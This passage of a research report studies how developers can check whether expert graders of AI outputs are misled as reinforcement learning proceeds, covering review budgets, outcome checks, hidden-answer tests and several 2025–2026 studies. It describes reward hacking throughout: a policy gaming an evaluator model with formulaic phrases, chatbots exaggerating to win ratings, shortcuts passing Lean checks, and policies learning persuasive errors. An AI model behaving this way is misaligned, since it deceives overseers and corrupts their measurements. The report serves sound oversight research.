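*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) examined how response length affects error detection, but it could not separate the effect of length from that of reading time, because longer responses took longer to read. No one appears to have varied the time experts are given to grade outputs from before and after reinforcement learning.

### Dividing a fixed number of expert hours

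Longer reviews also mean fewer reviews. Suppose a developer has ten expert-hours to estimate a checkpoint's accuracy, and the true value is 50%. That is enough time for 60 ten-minute reviews or 10 one-hour reviews.

Suppose the short reviews accept every right output but also 40% of the wrong ones. They will put accuracy at about 70%, a bias of 20 points, with a standard error of about 6 points. (The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance.) Suppose the long reviews are always right. They have no bias, but with only ten of them the standard error is about 16 points. The two kinds of error combine like this:

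typical total error = √(bias² + standard error²)

The result is about 21 points for the short reviews and 16 for the long ones, so the long reviews are better here. If the bias were below about 15 points, the short reviews would be better. But the developer doesn't know the bias and could not find it by collecting more short reviews.

A compromise is to give every sampled output a short review and then give a random subset a long one as well. Ten hours would pay for 24 short reviews and 6 long ones. The developer starts with the share that the short reviews accepted and corrects it by the average difference between the two verdicts in the subset:

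estimated accuracy = share accepted in all short reviews + average of (long verdict − short verdict) in the subset

An acceptance counts as 1 and a rejection as 0. If graders accept 18 of the 24 outputs in the short reviews, and the long reviews overturn one acceptance among the six outputs they cover, the estimate is 75% − 17% = 58%.

The table shows the typical total error of each plan, in percentage points, if short reviews make mistakes only by accepting wrong outputs:

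| Bias of short reviews | 60 short | 10 long | 24 short, 6 also long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| 10 | 12 | 16 | 15 |
| 20 | 21 | 16 | 17 |

The compromise is never the best of the three, but it is never much worse than the long reviews, and it is better than them when the short reviews are fairly reliable. So it is a sensible choice for a developer who doesn't know how inaccurate the short reviews are. It also produces examples of errors that a ten-minute review missed, which the developer can use to look for similar errors elsewhere.

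Six long reviews are too few to measure the bias itself. The developer would need about 60 to estimate a 20-point bias to within 10 points. More review time also strengthens the case for including some long reviews, because it reduces the standard error but not the bias of the short reviews. With 100 hours, an estimate from 600 short reviews would still be off by about 20 points, while one from 60 long and 240 short reviews would typically be off by 5 to 6 points.

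The subset has to be random, because if the developer sends only the doubtful outputs for long review, the correction will not apply to the rest. The long reviews should come from different people who haven't seen the verdicts from the short reviews. These reviewers should spend part of the hour solving the problem before opening the response, because the correction removes only the errors that a long review catches.

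## Checking expert verdicts against outcomes

Even an hour-long review relies on someone's judgement, so it will miss any error that careful experts share. An outcome check compares the expert's verdict with an event or finding that is independent of anyone who reads the output. The table lists five kinds of outcome check, roughly from least to most independent.

| Check | What settles the matter | Where people still come in |
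|---|---|---|
| Hidden answer | A match with an answer recorded beforehand | Someone wrote the answer and may have got it wrong |
| Hidden tests | How a program behaves on inputs kept out of training | Someone chose the inputs |
| Machine-checked proof | A small program that checks every logical step | Someone wrote the formal statement of the theorem |
| Executed plan | The results of carrying the plan out | Someone carries it out and often judges the results |
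| Later event | What happens in the world, such as a patient's recovery | Someone decides which event counts |

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) sort training rewards in a similar way in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. They warn that the less feedback depends on independent evidence, the more vulnerable it becomes to correlated errors and exploitation.

Real-world outcomes are the most independent check on expert verdicts, but they may also be the least informative. If a wrong dose harms one patient in twenty, a physician who approved every wrong dose would see no harm in 95% of those cases, whereas a correct answer key would expose every mistake. Developers will therefore usually need hidden answers or tests to measure experts' error rates, even though people write them, which makes them less independent.

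### Research ideas before and after execution

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) compared expert verdicts on research ideas before and after other researchers tried them out. The ideas came from an earlier study in which experts scored proposals for new ways of prompting language models. Experts had written some of the proposals, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the rest.

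Si and colleagues had 43 researchers each carry out one idea. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and the model had written the other 24. The ideas were assigned at random within each participant's preferred topics, and participants were not told whether an expert or the model had written theirs. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper on the results. Fifty-eight expert reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, then wrote 181 reviews.

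| Average score (1 to 10) | Experts' ideas | Model's ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, as a proposal | 4.60 | 5.38 |
| Overall, after execution | 3.97 | 3.41 |
| Effectiveness, as a proposal | 4.83 | 6.00 |
| Effectiveness, after execution | 4.78 | 4.13 |

The overall score fell by 1.98 points for the model's ideas and 0.63 for the experts' ideas, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). The effectiveness scores are more informative because reviewers of the proposals had to guess whether a method would work, while reviewers of the papers could see the results. On average, the guesses were about right for the experts' ideas and nearly two points too high for the model's.

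After execution, the experts' ideas scored higher than the model's on all four measures that both rounds of review used, but none of these differences was significant when each idea counted once. The experiment therefore does not establish that the experts' ideas were better, but it shows that the reviewers' original preference for the model's ideas disappeared. For most measures, an idea's score as a proposal was only weakly correlated with its score after execution.

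Changes to the ideas explain little of the drop. Participants made about three changes per project in both groups. In six of the model's projects, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but leaving out those six did not change the conclusions. A better explanation is that reviewers of the proposals often assumed the experiments would succeed. One found an idea exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Reviewers of the finished papers saw weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs.

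Nobody had optimized these ideas against the reviewers, so the study shows that expert judgement can mislead when it comes before the outcome, but not that training caused the mistake. The second round of scores also came from people reading papers, so it is only partly independent of readers' judgement. The result matters most for expert re-grading when the output is a plan, such as a course of treatment, because the expert has to imagine what would happen.

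### Showing raters the consequences first

If raters misjudge outputs because they have to predict the consequences, developers could show them those consequences before asking for a verdict. Liang and colleagues tried this with their advice chatbots. A customer who rates a conversation as soon as it ends relies on expectations that the chatbot has just shaped, so exaggeration can raise the rating. Liang and colleagues instead used a language model to simulate the customer's decision and its result. The rater gives a score after seeing both, so raising false hopes improves the chatbot's rating less.

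Two hundred people recruited online took part in a shopping task that tested the two kinds of training. Participants rated the chatbot once after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements. The measure of benefit was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, reaching 1 at the lowest available price.

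| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two chatbots almost identically before they knew the outcome, although one left them worse off than if they had bought nothing and the other helped them. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, participants' first ratings did not correlate significantly with how much they actually benefited.

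These participants were not experts. Their chatbots were also trained on a language model's ratings with direct preference optimization, rather than with the kind of reinforcement learning that rubric graders support. Direct preference optimization adjusts a model directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

A simulation cannot supply facts that the simulator lacks. In the shopping study, a table recorded whether each product had the required feature. But if a simulator wrongly predicts that 50 mg of a drug is safe, it will show the physician a recovering patient, and the physician may approve the dose with more confidence. Liang and colleagues argue that the policy has no incentive to distort the simulator's errors, because its output doesn't influence those errors. But the policy could still learn to recommend actions for which the simulator wrongly predicts good results. They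 also acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss long chains of cause and effect. Simulated consequences can make raters less dependent on the policy's claims, but they are an outcome check only if they draw on independent evidence.

### A few known answers during training

Known answers can also be used in the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics by prompting an evaluator model to judge whether each answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigned to "yes". In the main runs, the policy was also the evaluator. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching that of a policy rewarded for answers that were actually correct.

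As training continued, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four evaluator models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

The researchers then gave the evaluator the correct answers to some of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable with answers to 10% of the problems and declined only slightly with answers to 1%.

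Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor how the evaluator judges correctness. The way the reward is calculated may also help explain why so few known answers were enough, since the update depends on differences in reward between responses to the same problem. If the evaluator accepts one response with 99% probability and another with 90%, their rewards differ by about 0.1. If it has the answer, and accepts a right response with 99% probability and a wrong one with 1%, they differ by 4.6. A problem with a known answer could therefore have almost 50 times as strong an effect on the policy. Training with a reward that only counted acceptances might require more known answers.

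The experiment used language models as evaluators and a task with short numeric answers. It did not directly test whether known answers would make an expert harder to mislead. A developer who wants to test experts should also use problems whose answers were not used to compute the reward, because the policy will have learned from the ones that were.

### Proofs that later checks corrected

Mathematics is a good place to look for specialists who accepted an AI result that later turned out to be wrong, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what its readers think. There are few documented cases from 2025 and 2026, and none is clear-cut.

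One case comes from First Proof, a challenge in which mathematicians set research problems that they had solved but not published. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company at first believed its model's attempt at problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other people's analysis. OpenAI's chief scientist had included problem 2 among at least six promising solutions "based on feedback from experts", in a post that The Sociable quotes. OpenAI's statement doesn't identify the experts or what they said about problem 2. The case shows that a company with expert advice believed a wrong proof was likely correct, but not that a specialist had checked the proof and accepted it.

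In a second case, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026, *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*) built an automatic checker in which a language model proposes possible errors in each part of a proof, and the same or another model decides whether each error is real and serious. The checker found a mistake that human review and 12 rounds of AI review had missed in an early version of a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 50 years. It also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that the researchers gave it. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions held after revision. An expert who had judged these papers right overall would therefore have missed errors in some of the steps, even though the theorems were correct.

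In both cases the correction came from further reading by people or models. A proof assistant such as Lean, in which a small program verifies every logical step, provides a more independent check. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) reports that translating its arguments into Lean revealed gaps that several AI reviews had missed, though those reviews used language models in place of people.

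Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, describes a case in which a reviewer's doubt was correct. The journal reviewer doubted Fukui's proof of a famous problem about magic squares but could not locate the error, and recommended translating the proof into Lean, a proof assistant. The translation exposed a claim left unproved in the manuscript.

An objection raised after an expert accepts an output can also be wrong. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) covers reviews of ten OpenAI results and reports no confirmed serious error in a main result. One apparent error arose because PDF text-extraction software dropped the bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. A developer should check an objection against the original output before recording the expert's acceptance of that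 output as a mistake.

The shortage of known cases is weak evidence that specialists rarely accept wrong proofs, because people find these errors only when they recheck a proof that others have approved.

For some results, machine checking can now replace expert reading of the proof. Fukui recounts that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Within about a day, other people had rebuilt and checked it, and two Lean organizations had certified it, without journal refereeing. People still had to confirm that the formal statement expressed the hypothesis.

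### A procedure using hidden answers

A reply about chest pain has no Lean proof, but developers can still test the experts who grade such replies by including some problems with known answers:

1. Before training, collect problems with answers that calculation, testing or a known outcome has settled. Keep the answers out of the reward, and record them so that nobody can adjust them later. The organizers of First Proof posted their answers online in encrypted form, as *First Proof* (2026) describes.
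2. At each checkpoint, have the policy answer these problems, and sort the outputs into right and wrong by comparing them with the hidden answers.
3. Mix both groups with the ordinary outputs that the experts grade, in the same format and with the same time limit.
4. Calculate the experts' false positive and true positive rates separately for each checkpoint.
5. Stop treating the experts' verdicts as the gold signal if the false positive rate fails a limit set before training.

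Unlike planted errors, the wrong outputs here are mistakes that the policy made itself, so they reflect whatever training has done to it.

The limit can follow from how many mistakes the developer is willing to let through. If at most a share *w* of accepted outputs may be wrong, then:

highest tolerable false positive rate = *w* / (1 − *w*) × accuracy × true positive rate / (1 − accuracy)

Suppose at most 10% of accepted outputs may be wrong (*w* = 10%) and experts accept 90% of right outputs. If the policy is right 70% of the time, experts can accept up to 23% of its wrong outputs. If it is right half the time, they can accept only up to 10%. Experts therefore have to be more reliable on problems where the policy is wrong more often.

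Nie and colleagues use the same principle for automatic checkers. They cap how often a checker rejects valid solutions, the error they most want to avoid, and then reduce how often it accepts invalid ones as far as possible. In expert re-grading, the error to cap is accepting wrong outputs.

A measured rate can also fall below the limit by luck. Suppose the limit is 20%, and the developer wants experts whose true rate is exactly 20% to pass no more than 5% of the time. The table shows how many wrong outputs experts can accept and still pass, assuming their verdicts are independent.

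| Wrong outputs graded | Most they may accept | Chance of passing if the true rate is 20% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3% | 61% |
| 120 | 16 | 4% | 91% |

With 60 wrong outputs, good experts would fail the test at about four checkpoints in ten, so 120 is more sensible. Grading those and 120 right outputs, at ten minutes each, takes 40 hours of expert time per checkpoint.

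If the experts accept 12 of the 120 at the start, 15 at step 200 and 29 (24%) at step 400, their verdicts lose gold status at step 400. Verdicts on outputs from between steps 200 and 400 are also doubtful, since the rate may have crossed the limit anywhere in that range. The developer can still estimate accuracy from the verdicts by putting the newly measured error rates into the correction formula, but can no longer treat an individual acceptance as proof that an output is right. Setting the limit in advance matters because a developer who has already paid for the grading will have reasons to find 24% acceptable.

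*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026) describes the second round of First Proof, which had some elements of this procedure. Two or three specialists graded each anonymized proof, and the people who set the problems had already solved them. One system submitted a proof of the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, and both referees recommended rejecting it. Accepting it would have been a visible false positive. The organizers did not set out to measure the referees' error rates, and one wrong answer is far too small a sample to estimate them. The referees often complained that the AI proofs treated routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones, a pattern that could mislead a hurried reader.

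Before training, developers can screen mathematical graders with existing collections of errors. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) compiled 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors later corrected, and 16 First Proof attempts containing 24 errors that referees marked. The referees' marks are themselves expert verdicts, so they would omit any error that also misled the referees. Neither collection can replace testing graders on outputs from the developer's own policy.

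### Late, gamed and unrepresentative outcomes

Outcomes often arrive too late to affect the training run. Si and colleagues gave participants three months to carry out 43 projects, which took about 4,400 hours in total. Results like these could help a developer choose experts to grade the next policy, but not decide whether to stop training the current one.

A policy can also exploit a check. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a research project in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition, not a real proof. In another project, a human reviewer noticed that a statement Lean had accepted was true only because a class of objects it mentioned contained nothing except the zero function. Hiding the answers or tests prevents direct exploitation, but the protection weakens if a developer keeps choosing the checkpoint that scores best on them, because that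 selection is a slow form of training on the hidden set. Some of the set should therefore stay unused until the end.

Wrong outputs may become rare as policies improve. In the third round of First Proof (October 2026), the best system solved nine of ten problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). At that accuracy, a developer would need about 1,200 problems to collect 120 wrong outputs.

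Problems with hidden answers may not resemble the rest, and this is the hardest difficulty to remove. They tend to have short, definite answers that an expert can work out again, whereas judging a medical reply often means assessing its advice and emphasis and noticing missing warnings. Experts who fail on the checkable problems probably cannot be trusted on the others, but those who pass may still be unreliable when there is nothing to recalculate.

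Training can widen this difference. A developer might reward correctness on the checkable problems and use a rubric grader for everything else. Rewarding correctness misled people far less in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, so the policy may learn persuasive errors only on the rubric-graded problems. Tests on hidden-answer problems would then understate how often the experts are misled. To avoid this, the developer would have to use the rubric grader on problems like the hidden-answer ones during training, even though a more accurate reward was available.
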